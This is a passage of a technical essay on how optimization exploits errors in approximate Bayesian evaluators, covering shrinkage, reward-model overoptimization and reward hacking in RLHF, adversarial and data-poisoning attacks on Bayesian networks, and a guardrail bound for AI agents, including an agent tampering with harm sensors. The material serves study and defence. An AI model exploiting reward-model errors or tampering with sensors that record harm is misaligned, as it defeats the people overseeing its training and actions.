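This is called shrinkage because it pulls every score toward the mean. If m is 0 and both variances are 1, the evaluator halves each score. The highest-scoring of 20,000 options will score about 5.7 on average and be worth about 2.85, so the halved score is right on average. The same formula works for any number of options.

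This correction requires knowing how large the errors are. An evaluator that assumes the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, when the true figure is 1, multiplies scores by 0.8 instead of 0.5 and values the winner at about 4.6.

Shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged when every option has the same error variance, but it can change the choice when the variances differ. In an example from the comments on the essay, nine boxes each contain 45 gold coins, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. The labels read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. A tenth box contains 50 coins and is labeled accurately. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

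Shrinkage avoids this mistake, and we can apply it without knowing what the boxes contain. The nine labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes. The shrinkage factor is therefore 5 / 71.5, or 0.07, and the label of 60 shrinks to 49.4, just below the accurate 50.

The calculation relied on knowing how the dice worked. Ben-Haim objects that the Bayesian remedy needs a source for its two distributions. Websites that run thousands of experiments can get them from past results. For such platforms, Mudd and colleagues (2025) propose a version of the remedy that adjusts the shrinkage for each experiment and depends less on the choice of prior. For an approximate posterior, the error distribution is the distribution of inference gaps, and measuring those gaps requires exact posteriors. An evaluator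 can compute exact posteriors for small or simulated problems, but the gaps there may be much smaller than on the options an optimizer submits.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Normal errors have light tails, so very large ones are extremely rare. If the errors have heavy tails instead, the option with the highest estimate may be no better than one picked at random.

Suppose again that true values are normal with a variance of 1, but the size of the error exceeds t with probability 1/t² for any t above 1, and half the errors are positive. Among 20,000 options, about one will be overrated by more than 100 and about two by more than 71. The true values differ by only a few points, so the winner is nearly always the option with the largest error, and its true value averages about 0, compared with 2.85 when the errors were normal.

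The right correction factor now also varies with the score. Under this error distribution, an option that scores 3 is worth about 0.9 on average, and one that scores 100 is worth about 0.03. A very high score is mainly evidence of a mistake, so a well-informed evaluator would prefer the option that scored 3.

In 2024, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso proved a similar result for language models. Developers usually penalize a model during training for moving far from its original behavior, as measured by KL divergence. If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, a model can keep this penalty small and still achieve an arbitrarily high average score with no real improvement, by giving a tiny probability to enormously overrated outputs. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty leads to real improvement. The reward models they tested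 appeared to have light-tailed errors, though they warned that future ones might not.

### Error bars on probabilities

An exact Bayesian does not need error bars on its own probabilities. If a bet pays 10 when a coin lands heads and loses 10 otherwise, only the probability of heads matters, not whether 50% is a well-established figure or a rough guess.

Approximation errors matter when an approximate Bayesian chooses among many bets. Suppose 40 bets each have a true 50% chance of winning 10 and otherwise lose 10, but the evaluator's probability estimates have a standard error of 10 percentage points. The best-looking bet will appear to have about a 72% chance of winning and a value of about +4.3, when it is really worth 0. The evaluator would choose it over a certain gain of 1.

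One proposal is therefore for an approximate Bayesian to keep error bars on its probabilities, convert them into error bars on each option's value, and choose the option with the highest lower bound. Subtracting two standard errors from 72% leaves 52%. At that probability the bet is worth only about +0.3, so the evaluator takes the certain +1.

The size of the deduction depends on the number of options. One version of the proposal deducts two standard deviations for 40 options, which is about right, and five for 200,000, which is too many. A normal error exceeds five standard deviations about once in 3.5 million cases, so a set of 200,000 options would contain such an overestimate only about 6% of the time. The winner's error averages about 4.5 standard deviations with 200,000 options, and it would take about two million options for that average to reach five.

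The evaluator can reduce the deduction by excluding the many options that have no realistic chance of winning. It draws error bars around all the scores, discards options whose bars fall entirely below the leader's, recalculates the deduction for those that remain, and repeats the process. If this leaves 40 of 200,000 options, the deduction falls from 4.5 standard deviations to 2.2. Options can also share errors, so a million options can't have a million independent errors if all the errors come from a few dozen uncertain probabilities.

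The deduction is still cruder than shrinkage. In the example with 20,000 options and equal variances, the deduction would be about 4.0, but the winner is overrated by only 2.85, because part of its high score comes from its true value. This excess caution may be acceptable when the rough size of the errors is known but there is no good prior over true values. Heavy-tailed errors are a bigger problem, because a deduction of a few standard deviations no longer covers the largest ones.

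### Mixtures of value functions

An evaluator that knows all the facts may still be uncertain what to value. Stuart Armstrong proposed maximizing a weighted average of many candidate value functions. Abram Demski replied in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that such an average is itself imperfect. This objection matters most when a powerful search maximizes the average.

Suppose the correct value function has a weight of 20%. Option A is worth 5 under every candidate, while option B is worth 10 under the incorrect candidates and −10 under the correct one. B's weighted average is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so the evaluator chooses it. If all values lie between 0 and 1, the correct function is guaranteed to have any influence on the result only if its weight is above one half. Below that, an option worth 1 under all the other candidates and 0 under the correct one beats an option worth 0 under the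 others and 1 under the correct one.

Real candidates would overlap more than this, since they all have to fit the same evidence about what people want. But their values would mostly match for familiar options and differ for strange ones. Demski expects a strong search to look among the strange options, because some candidates assign much higher values to them than any familiar option can achieve.

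Armstrong replied that the guarantee requires a weight above one half only if value rises and falls roughly in proportion to resources. If the correct function includes steep losses for giving up anything essential, even a small weight protects it. In the example, if B were worth −100 under the correct function, its average would be 8 − 20 = −12, and the evaluator would reject B. He also argued that if the correct value function is defined as the outcome of a specified process, a large enough set of candidates will contain it.

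The reply works if the designer knows that the losses are steep and has included them in the candidate functions, but not if another candidate assigns an equally extreme gain to the same option. Demski preferred to look for guarantees that don't require the correct function to be among the candidates. He also mentioned multiplying the values together, with the weights as exponents, instead of averaging them. An option worth 0 under any candidate then scores 0 overall, though he expected this rule to have other problems. Armstrong and Demski agreed that including more information about uncertainty reduces the problem, but that it isn't clear whether doing so can remove it.

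### Reward models and ensembles

Researchers can measure these effects in language-model training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and engineers train a reward model to predict which response people will prefer. The engineers then train the language model to maximize the reward minus a coefficient β times its KL divergence from the starting model. The reward model is the evaluator, and the training procedure is the optimizer.

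In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced the standard experiment. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. As they optimized against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

In 2024, Thomas Coste and colleagues trained several proxies and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. They found that the more pessimistic rules reduced the problem. The same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles helped but did not solve it. When every proxy in an ensemble rewarded the same irrelevant feature, their scores agreed, and the language model could still exploit that feature.

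### Optimistic and pessimistic rewards

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) showed how these rules are related. With a known reward r, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β). When r is uncertain, with mean μ and variance σ², there are two natural ways to replace r with a single number.

The optimistic way interprets exp(r/β) as the probability that a response is "optimal" and averages it over the possible rewards. The effective reward is then

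β × log E[exp(r/β)]

which equals μ + σ²/(2β) if r is normal. Uncertainty therefore raises the reward. The exponential grows faster and faster, so a chance of a very high reward counts for more than an equal chance of a very low one. Hahami and colleagues call this the Bayesian-optimal use of an uncertain reward under their definition of optimality. An evaluator that simply averaged the possible rewards would use μ, with no bonus, so the optimism comes from the exponential and not from Bayes' rule.

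For the pessimistic way, an imaginary adversary picks a less favorable distribution for r, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence from the original. The effective reward is

−β × log E[exp(−r/β)]

or μ − σ²/(2β) in the normal case. With a mean of 5, a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.5, the optimistic reward is 6 and the pessimistic one is 4. At β = 0.1, they are 10 and 0. A training run that used the optimistic formula would actively seek out responses the reward model is unsure about.

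The rules that Coste and colleagues tested are special cases of the pessimistic formula. The formula approaches the mean as β grows and the minimum as β approaches zero. For a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the difference with ten reward models, eight of which give a suspicious response a high score and two a low one. If the high scores are 2 and the low scores are −2, the mean is 1.2.

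| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Mean − variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −1.64 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −13.02 |

At β = 1, the adversary raises the weight of the two dissenters from 20% to 93%. The exact formula never goes below −2, the lowest score any member gave, but the variance formula does, because a normal distribution with the same variance would include rewards much lower than any member predicted.

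Small ensembles also give unreliable variance estimates. For normally distributed scores, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from K members is √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members. Reducing it to 10% would take 201 members. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because the exact formula depends on finer details of the distribution, which are even harder to estimate reliably from a few members.

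The optimizer can also exploit errors in the variance. If five members' scores behave like independent normal draws, their estimated variance will be less than a quarter of the true variance about 9% of the time. Among 1,000 responses that should all receive a large penalty, about 90 would receive less than a quarter of it, and the search would favor those.

The paper is purely theoretical. It notes that the penalty helps only if the estimated variance tracks the real uncertainty. Ordinary training makes this harder because it gives the same label to a preference held with 51% confidence and one held with 99% confidence.

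### A sparse Bayesian reward model

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, built uncertainty into a single reward model. A language model reads the prompt and response and produces a probability distribution for each of 1,024 non-negative features. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the weights are also uncertain and non-negative. The priors favor values near zero, so only a few features should matter for any response. The exact posterior is intractable, so the model uses amortized variational inference instead. This added only 1.3% to the training time of an 8-billion-parameter model.

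To test the Bayesian reward model under selection, Duan and colleagues generated up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and used each reward model to select the response it scored highest. A separate gold model then scored the selections. With responses from the newer of two small Gemma models, an ordinary reward model gave its own selections the highest scores, but the gold model gave them the lowest. For the Bayesian model's selections, both its own scores and the gold scores kept rising as the number of responses grew.

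The Bayesian model also relied less on length. On a set of difficult pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.488 to 0.123. But accuracy on those pairs rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, so the model still preferred the worse response in most of them.

The benefits for language-model training were less consistent. Duan and colleagues trained two language models with the new reward and tested them on eight benchmarks. Their paper reports average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points over the original models, but averaging its individual results gives gains of only 7.5 and 0.2. Two reading and trivia benchmarks account for nearly all of the larger gain. In a blind comparison of 50 pairs, two human experts preferred the trained model's response 51% of the time and the original model's 31% of the time. Neither the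 benchmarks nor the expert comparison shows whether the Bayesian design helped or whether training against any decent reward model would have had the same effect.

This reward has no deduction for uncertainty. Where the method works, it seems to be because the prior discourages reliance on irrelevant features, which makes the reward model itself more accurate. Because weights are restricted to positive values, the model can reduce an undesirable feature's weight to zero but can't make the feature a penalty. One of the 20 most heavily weighted features responded to bad refusals, such as declining to explain how to blow up a balloon, so a language model could still gain reward by activating it.

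### Checking the direction of each update

An uncertainty correction doesn't have to use an ensemble. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) bases its correction on how training uses the reward scores. The language model writes several responses to a prompt, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so it reinforces a bad response if an error gives that response a positive advantage.

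Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the reward model would have to change to reverse the sign. The last layer of a reward model multiplies a list of features by a list of weights. If A is a response's advantage and D is the distance between its features and the group's average features, the smallest change in the weights that can reverse the sign has length

Δ = |A| / D

The method then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets the degree of caution. Suppose D is 4 and ε is 0.2. An advantage of 2 has a Δ of 0.5 and becomes 1.2. An advantage of 0.2 has a Δ of 0.05 and becomes −0.6, so training discourages the response. For positive advantages, the method in effect subtracts ε × D, which penalizes responses whose features are unusual for their group.

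Ono and colleagues trained small Pythia and Qwen2.5 language models to summarize posts and follow instructions, and used a gold model to compare the models' responses with human-written ones. They also tested an ensemble of three reward models with a variance penalty. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won.

| Task and model | Before training | No correction | Ensemble penalty | SignCert-PO |
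|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

The ensemble penalty helped only on the instruction tasks, where uncorrected training had made the models worse, and it mostly just undid that decline. On summaries, it reduced real gains, and the smallest model ended below its starting point. To keep the total size comparable, each ensemble member was smaller than the single reward model, and may have been less accurate as a result.

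SignCert-PO did best in five of the six cases. In the sixth, Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, a method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3%. The figures probably overstate the performance of all the methods, since Ono and colleagues chose each one's settings using the same gold-model win rate that they report. Some results also come from a single run.

SignCert-PO kept the language model in a region where the reward model's accuracy stayed around 60%, while without correction it fell toward 50%, the level of guessing. But it didn't replace the KL penalty. In the smallest model, with β reduced to 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without the correction. The calculation of Δ also assumes that only the last layer is wrong. Δ predicted fairly well which signs would stay the same when the whole reward model was changed, with a rank correlation of 0.72. However, those changes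 were random, and an error the reward model learned from its training data can have a large Δ.

### When an uncertainty penalty helps

Penalizing uncertainty is useful when the evaluator is more uncertain about the options it misjudges most. But disagreement within an ensemble reflects only part of the error. For example, suppose each member's score contains two errors, each with a standard deviation of 1, one shared by all members and one unique to that member. If an optimizer uses one member to choose from 200,000 equally good options, that member overrates the winner by about 6.4 on average. Using the mean of five members reduces this to about 5.0, but no number of members can reduce it below 4.5, because the shared error remains and doesn't affect how much the members disagree.

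Approximate posteriors often share errors in this way. In the earlier example of two correlated strains on a machine, a factorized variational fit gave a score of about +10 to an option worth −52.5. Ten such fits would give nearly the same score, so even a large penalty on the variance between them would barely lower the score. Ten MCMC chains stuck in the same peak would agree just as closely.

Penalizing uncertainty can concentrate the search on errors to which the evaluator assigns low uncertainty. Suppose an evaluator badly overrates 1,000 options and assigns high uncertainty to 990 of them. A penalty large enough to eliminate those 990 leaves the ten with low uncertainty, and if these score higher than the accurately rated options, the search selects one of them.

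Comparing past winners' scores with how they turned out can reveal shared errors, because the outcomes don't depend on the evaluator's beliefs. In the comments on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski gives the example of an evaluator for which options scoring above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. Once the evaluator has learned to correct those scores, its top choices will be options that score about 0.989. Learning such a correction requires a record of similar options with known outcomes, and rare harms may not appear in that record.

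## Attacks on Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a posterior distribution over its weights, where an ordinary network has a single set of weights. The posterior combines a prior with the training data, which make some settings of the weights more probable than others. The Bayesian network predicts by averaging the outputs of many networks drawn from the posterior. When these networks disagree, the averaged prediction is less certain, and an evaluator can treat that as a warning. The exact posterior is intractable for networks of any useful size, so in practice the networks are sampled approximately, using variational inference or MCMC.

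Many researchers expected Bayesian neural networks to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. A Bayesian neural network combines the predictions of many networks, and an input that fools one might not fool the others. Two theoretical arguments supported this expectation.

### The case for robustness

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved that an idealized Bayesian network can't be confidently wrong in this way. The theorem has two conditions:

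- The network fits its training data perfectly, and its architecture ignores every change that leaves the true label the same, such as moving a digit slightly to one side.
- Its uncertainty rises so quickly away from the training data that it is confident only near a training image, or near a version of one produced by such a change.

The network's output is continuous, so around each training image there is a region where it stays confident and correct. The second condition requires it to be uncertain everywhere else, so it can't make a confident mistake. This condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, and Gal and Smith point out that they haven't proved that any such network exists.

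Other experiments used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a form of MCMC that uses the slope of the posterior to make long moves. Researchers often call it the gold standard for Bayesian networks. On simple synthetic digits, an attack changed the HMC network's predicted label for 14% of images, compared with 10% for random noise of the same size. For an ordinary network, the figures were 52% and 3%.

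Dropout, a form of variational inference that takes little computation and randomly switches off parts of a single network, did worse. In some regions far from the training data, its predictions were confident where HMC's were not, and it classified meaningless images from those regions with high confidence. To the extent that HMC is close to exact, these mistakes come from dropout's approximation of the posterior.

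Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input increases the network's error fastest. The second argument, made by Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, is that these gradients cancel out in a Bayesian network. Real images occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values. With unlimited data, a large enough network makes no errors on this surface, so the gradient can only point away from it. But the data don't determine how the network behaves off the surface. For every network that slopes one way there, another fits the data equally well and slopes the opposite way. If the prior gives both the same probability, the average slope is zero.

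This result requires unlimited data, a very large and fully trained network, a smooth surface, an uninformative prior and the exact posterior. The argument also had a gap. The networks that slope each way must have the same total probability, and finding an opposite for each network doesn't guarantee this. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022), by the same six researchers, calls the earlier result a conjecture and proves it for infinitely wide networks when the data lie on a flat surface, such as a line or plane through the origin. In a test with data on a line, the average slope away from the line was 0.056 with 16 hidden neurons and 0.013 with 512 for HMC networks, compared with 0.434 and 0.123 for ordinary networks of the same sizes.

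A zero gradient doesn't rule out adversarial examples. A function can be flat at one point and steep a short distance away, and the theorem covers only attacks that rely on the gradient.

### The *Attacking Bayes* experiments

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, compared HMC with three variational methods: dropout, a factorized approximation over the weights, and function-space inference, which fits the distribution of the network's outputs and was then the state of the art for uncertainty. The attacker had full knowledge of each model. There were three tasks:

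1. **Label prediction.** The network classifies altered images.
2. **Detecting altered inputs.** Half the images are ordinary and half are altered. The system rejects the images it is least certain about and classifies the rest.
3. **Detecting shifted data.** Half the images are digits and half are clothing, which a digit classifier should reject. The attack alters the clothing images to make the network more certain about them.

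For the second and third tasks, the score is the average accuracy on the remaining images as the share rejected rises from 0% to 99%. Random rejection scores about 50. A perfect detector scores about 85, and one that rejects all the ordinary images first scores about 15. The paper gives 87.5 and 12.5, but those figures come from approximating curved accuracy graphs as straight lines. The table shows the results for handwritten digits, all from the same small architecture.

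| Method | Accuracy before attack (%) | Accuracy after attack (%) | Detecting altered inputs | Detecting clothing before attack | Detecting clothing after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3 | 0.6 | 60.2 | 83.9 | 47.2 |
| Dropout | 99.4 | 0.5 | 27.3 | 83.9 | 20.0 |
| Factorized | 99.2 | 0.6 | 20.3 | 83.9 | 18.0 |
| Function-space | 99.3 | 0.6 | 17.5 | 84.1 | 15.5 |
| Ordinary network | 99.3 | 1.1 | – | – | – |

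The Bayesian networks were no better than the ordinary one at labeling altered images. On small color photographs, the alterations reduced the three variational methods' accuracy from 93–95% to 4–5%, about the same as an ordinary network's. HMC required too much computation to run on the larger networks used for these photographs.

In summarizing their uncertainty results, Feng and colleagues write that every method came close to the worst possible score at detecting altered inputs. But HMC scored 60.2 on digits, which is better than random, and 41.3 when the main task was classifying clothing, where the other methods scored between 24 and 29. After an attack, the variational methods tended to reject ordinary images and keep altered ones, so an evaluator that used them to filter out uncertain options would mostly remove unaltered ones.

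### Errors in earlier tests

Carbone and colleagues reported that HMC networks classified 97% of altered digits correctly. When Feng and colleagues corrected the code, accuracy fell to 2.2%. For variational networks, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 0.07%.

One error affected all the earlier work they examined. Standard attack software expects a network's raw scores and converts them into probabilities. Bayesian networks already output probabilities, so the software converted them a second time. With two classes, this turns 99% and 1% into 73% and 27%, which weakens the attack. Carbone and colleagues' code also averaged the gradients of the sampled networks. A stronger test would have averaged the networks' predictions first, then used the gradient of the loss for that average. Numerical overflow then turned many gradients into exact zeros, which could easily be mistaken for the cancellation that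 the theory predicted.

In a separate 2018 paper, Smith and Gal reported that uncertainty could reveal altered photographs of cats and dogs. Their code accidentally erased most of the information in the noisy images used for comparison, and the network's uncertainty about what remained was very low. With this and other errors fixed, detection was no better than chance. Feng and colleagues dispute only the experiments that seemed to confirm the gradient argument in real networks, not its mathematics.

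### What the HMC result means

Of the methods used for these networks, HMC comes closest to exact inference, yet its accuracy collapsed as completely as that of methods that need less computation. If its samples resemble the exact posterior, then the exact posterior also mislabels the altered digits, and the cause is the prior and the model. That is plausible, since a typical prior over weights doesn't express the belief that a slightly altered 4 is still a 4. Feng and colleagues cite work by Arno Blaas and Stephen Roberts in which priors that favored small weights made variational networks more robust but left them unable to fit the data.

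However, the HMC samples may not have been very close to exact. An appendix describes a run on 10,000 of the 60,000 training images that discarded 100 samples and kept the next 100, with only 20 very small steps between samples. The network has about 100,000 weights, so such a short chain probably explored only the area around one peak of the posterior. The appendix gives an accuracy of about 96%, so the results in the table may come from a different run. Training on fewer images also leaves more uncertainty, which could explain some of HMC's advantage at detection.

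Simpler models provide firmer evidence because their posteriors have exact formulas. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked a Bayesian linear regression that predicted California house prices, aiming to move each prediction to twice the average price. Changing the inputs by a distance of 0.2 reduced the typical difference between the prediction and this target from 2.27 to 0.36. The inference gap was zero throughout. The model responded correctly to the false inputs, but it was misspecified because it could not represent the possibility that someone had falsified them.

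They also attacked a tiny neural network whose posterior was sampled by MCMC, in a scenario where a winery reports slightly false measurements to a rating agency. The false report raised the predicted probability that the wine's quality exceeded 7.5 from nearly zero to over 90%. In a related test on the wine's estimated market value, attackers who didn't know the network's architecture did almost as well as those who did.

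An attacker can also tamper with the training data. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) studies an attacker who deletes or duplicates observations before a Bayesian model learns from them. In a regression with an exact posterior and 200 observations, 100 such changes moved the estimate of one coefficient from about 2 to about 0, but in other experiments deleting a handful of observations was enough to reverse a decision. An observation's influence on an option's score is the posterior covariance between the option's payoff and the observation's log-likelihood. A decision maker can use the same calculation to find which observations a decision depends on.

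One could separate the two sources of error in a neural network by attacking an approximate posterior and then computing the exact posterior's prediction for the same altered inputs. If the exact prediction is right, the approximation is at fault, and if it is also wrong, the model or the prior is at fault. One would also have to attack the exact posterior directly, because an attack designed for the approximation may miss the exact posterior's weaknesses.

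Gloeckler and colleagues made the first of these comparisons for amortized inference, using MCMC as the reference. Nobody appears to have made either comparison for a Bayesian image classifier with a posterior known to be accurate. Feng and colleagues attacked each method separately. Gal and Smith compared dropout with HMC on the same inputs, but only for uncertainty. Small regression problems are a practical place to start because an infinitely wide Bayesian network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, whose posterior has an exact formula. Bortolussi and colleagues used this equivalence to compare slopes, but not to measure how much an attack changes each prediction.

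### Putting the attacker in the model

One remedy for a model that ignores the attacker is to include the attacker in it. In the original alarm model, the probability of a fault when the alarm is silent is about 0.11%. If the model also assumes that sellers disconnect the alarm on half of all faulty machines, that probability rises to 0.58%. An option that gains 10 without a fault and loses 5,000 with one then has an expected value of −19.1, compared with +4.7 under the original model.

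Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, apply this idea to neural networks. They describe the attacker by a probability distribution over altered inputs, given the original input and the network's weights, and derive two kinds of defense from it. A reactive defense infers what the original input might have been and averages the predictions over the possibilities. A proactive defense changes the training so that weights become probable only if they predict the right label across the range of likely alterations.

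The table shows their results on handwritten digits.

| Defense | Accuracy before attack (%) | Accuracy after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 6 |
| Standard adversarial training | 87 | 14 |
| Proactive, mixture of known attacks | 97 | 70 |
| Proactive, attacker learned by a neural network | 96 | 60 |
| Reactive, fixed beliefs about weights | 87 | 77 |
| Reactive, updated beliefs about weights | 89 | 81 |

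These attacks were weaker than those in *Attacking Bayes*. They changed an image by a Euclidean length of at most 2, whereas *Attacking Bayes* allowed all 784 pixels to change by 0.3, which gives a length of 8.4. The standard adversarial training used only one-step attacks, so it was probably a weak baseline. The mixture also included the kind of attack used in the test, so the learned attacker's 60% is a better guide to performance against an unfamiliar attack.

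The reactive defenses have the highest accuracy under attack, but their probabilities are poor. On unaltered digits, the version with updated beliefs averaged a log loss of 3.46 nats, compared with 0.12 for the undefended network. If nearly all of that loss came from the 11% of digits it misclassified, it typically gave those digits' true labels a probability of around 10⁻¹⁴. An evaluator that multiplied such probabilities by large stakes could make terrible decisions despite the defense's high accuracy.

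None of these defenses computes the exact posterior of its own model. The proactive ones use variational inference and replace the logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms, which is easier to compute but changes the objective. The reactive ones treat the training images as the only possible originals, and the version with fixed beliefs also assumes that a new input reveals nothing about the weights. Both reactive versions need the probability that the attacker would turn each training image into the one received, and many attacks have no formula for this. Arce and colleagues don't compare their results with an exact posterior, so the size of the remaining inference error is unknown.

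The description of the attacker can also be wrong. If sellers disconnect the alarm on every faulty machine, a machine with a silent alarm has a 1.05% chance of being faulty. An option that gains 10 without a fault and loses 1,200 with one is then worth about −2.7. An evaluator that assumes sellers disconnect the alarm on only half of the faulty machines would give it a score of about +3.0.

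## Bounding the risk of harm with a cautious posterior

An evaluator that doesn't know how often sellers disconnect alarms can average over several theories. For example, it might give equal weight to two theories, one that sellers disconnect half the alarms on faulty machines and one that they disconnect all of them. If an alarm is silent, the probability of a fault is 0.58% under the first theory and 1.05% under the second, and the average is about 0.82%. An evaluator that rejects any machine with a risk above 1% would accept this one, although the risk exceeds that limit under the second theory, which it considered as likely as the first.

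*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a guardrail, a program that checks an AI agent's intended actions and blocks the risky ones. It judges each action by the plausible theory that predicts the most harm. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, an action is safe when none of them predicts harm from it. Yoshua Bengio had outlined this reasoning in a February 2024 essay, *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*. Pessimistic reward models rely on a similar idea, but the guardrail version comes with a proof.

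### The bound

In the proof, each theory is a probability distribution over everything the evaluator will ever observe. Later observations can depend on earlier ones, as they do when an agent's actions affect what happens next. The proof assumes that the set of theories is countable, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that it includes the true theory with a prior weight above zero.

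The evaluator ranks the theories by posterior weight. A theory counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose the weights are 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%, and α is 5%. The third theory is plausible because 10% is more than 5% of 95%, but the fourth is not, because 4% is less than 5% of 99%. The fifth also fails. If only the third theory predicts harm, with a probability of 50%, averaging gives a risk of 5% and the cautious rule gives 50%.

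Let δ be the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the plausible theories

The exact bound holds at all times and for all possible actions at once, unless the observations are so misleading that the true theory drops out of the plausible set. An agent that searches through a billion actions therefore has no better chance of defeating the bound than one that proposes a single action.

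### Why the true theory stays plausible

Suppose the true theory gives the next alarm a 50% chance of sounding, a rival theory gives it 90%, and each has a weight of 1/2. If the alarm sounds, the true theory's weight falls to 0.36, and if it stays silent, the weight rises to 0.83. The inverse of the weight goes from 2 to either 2.8 or 1.2. These outcomes are equally likely, so the inverse is still 2 on average.

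With any number of rivals, the inverse of the true theory's weight never rises on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. By Ville's inequality, such a quantity has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. If the true theory starts with a weight of 10% and δ is 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that its weight never falls below 0.5%. In that case, any α below 0.5% keeps the true theory in the plausible set.

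A smaller prior weight on the true theory requires a smaller α. Bengio's essay suggests a prior that halves with every extra bit in a theory's description. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe, about as many as 12 characters of text, its prior weight is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. With δ at 5%, α must then be below 4 × 10⁻³². With α that small, so many theories could count as plausible that some would predict harm from almost any action.

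The evaluator also doesn't know the true theory's prior weight, so someone has to assume a lower limit for it. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critical note on the bound, asks whether anyone can enforce its assumptions without presupposing what the guarantee was meant to establish. This is hard to do when choosing α.

If the evaluator's theories don't include the true one, the posterior may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the evaluator's only theories are that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. As the flips continue, the evaluator will become almost certain of one theory, then almost certain of the other, and keep switching between them forever.

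An agent might also tamper with the sensors that record harm. One theory could define harm as what really happens, and another as what the sensors record. Both make the same predictions until the sensors first fail, so a small enough α will very probably keep both plausible. If tampering counts as harm under the theory based on what really happens, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Once the sensors have made a false record, the observations start to favor the sensor-based theory, which is wrong.

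Bengio and colleagues proved a simpler bound for independent observations drawn from a fixed distribution. After enough observations, the guardrail needs to check only the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. The proof doesn't establish how many observations are enough.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random set of up to ten features, which the agent can see. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. Each of the 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible lists is a theory with the same prior weight.

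The machine explodes if a single reward exceeds a threshold, set at about the average reward of a typical game's best arm. The most rewarding arms are therefore also the most dangerous. The agent chooses at random but favors arms with high expected rewards. Each guardrail rejects any arm whose estimated risk exceeds a set limit. A game lasts up to 25 pulls and ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail rejects every arm. The table summarizes the results from 10,000 games.

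| Source of the risk estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| The true list | Almost no explosions at strict limits, but many at a limit of 10% |
| Average over the posterior | No explosions at strict limits; frequent explosions and generally less reward than with the true list at looser ones |
| Most cautious plausible list, α near 0 | Few explosions and little reward, because it rejected almost every arm |
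| Most cautious plausible list, α near 1 | Frequent explosions, because it rarely rejected an arm |
| Rule for independent observations | About as cautious as α near 0 |

Even a guardrail that is given the true list allows many explosions at a limit of 10%, because 25 pulls with a 10% risk each have a 93% chance of causing at least one. At intermediate values of α, the cautious guardrail performed much like averaging. It sometimes had more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse.

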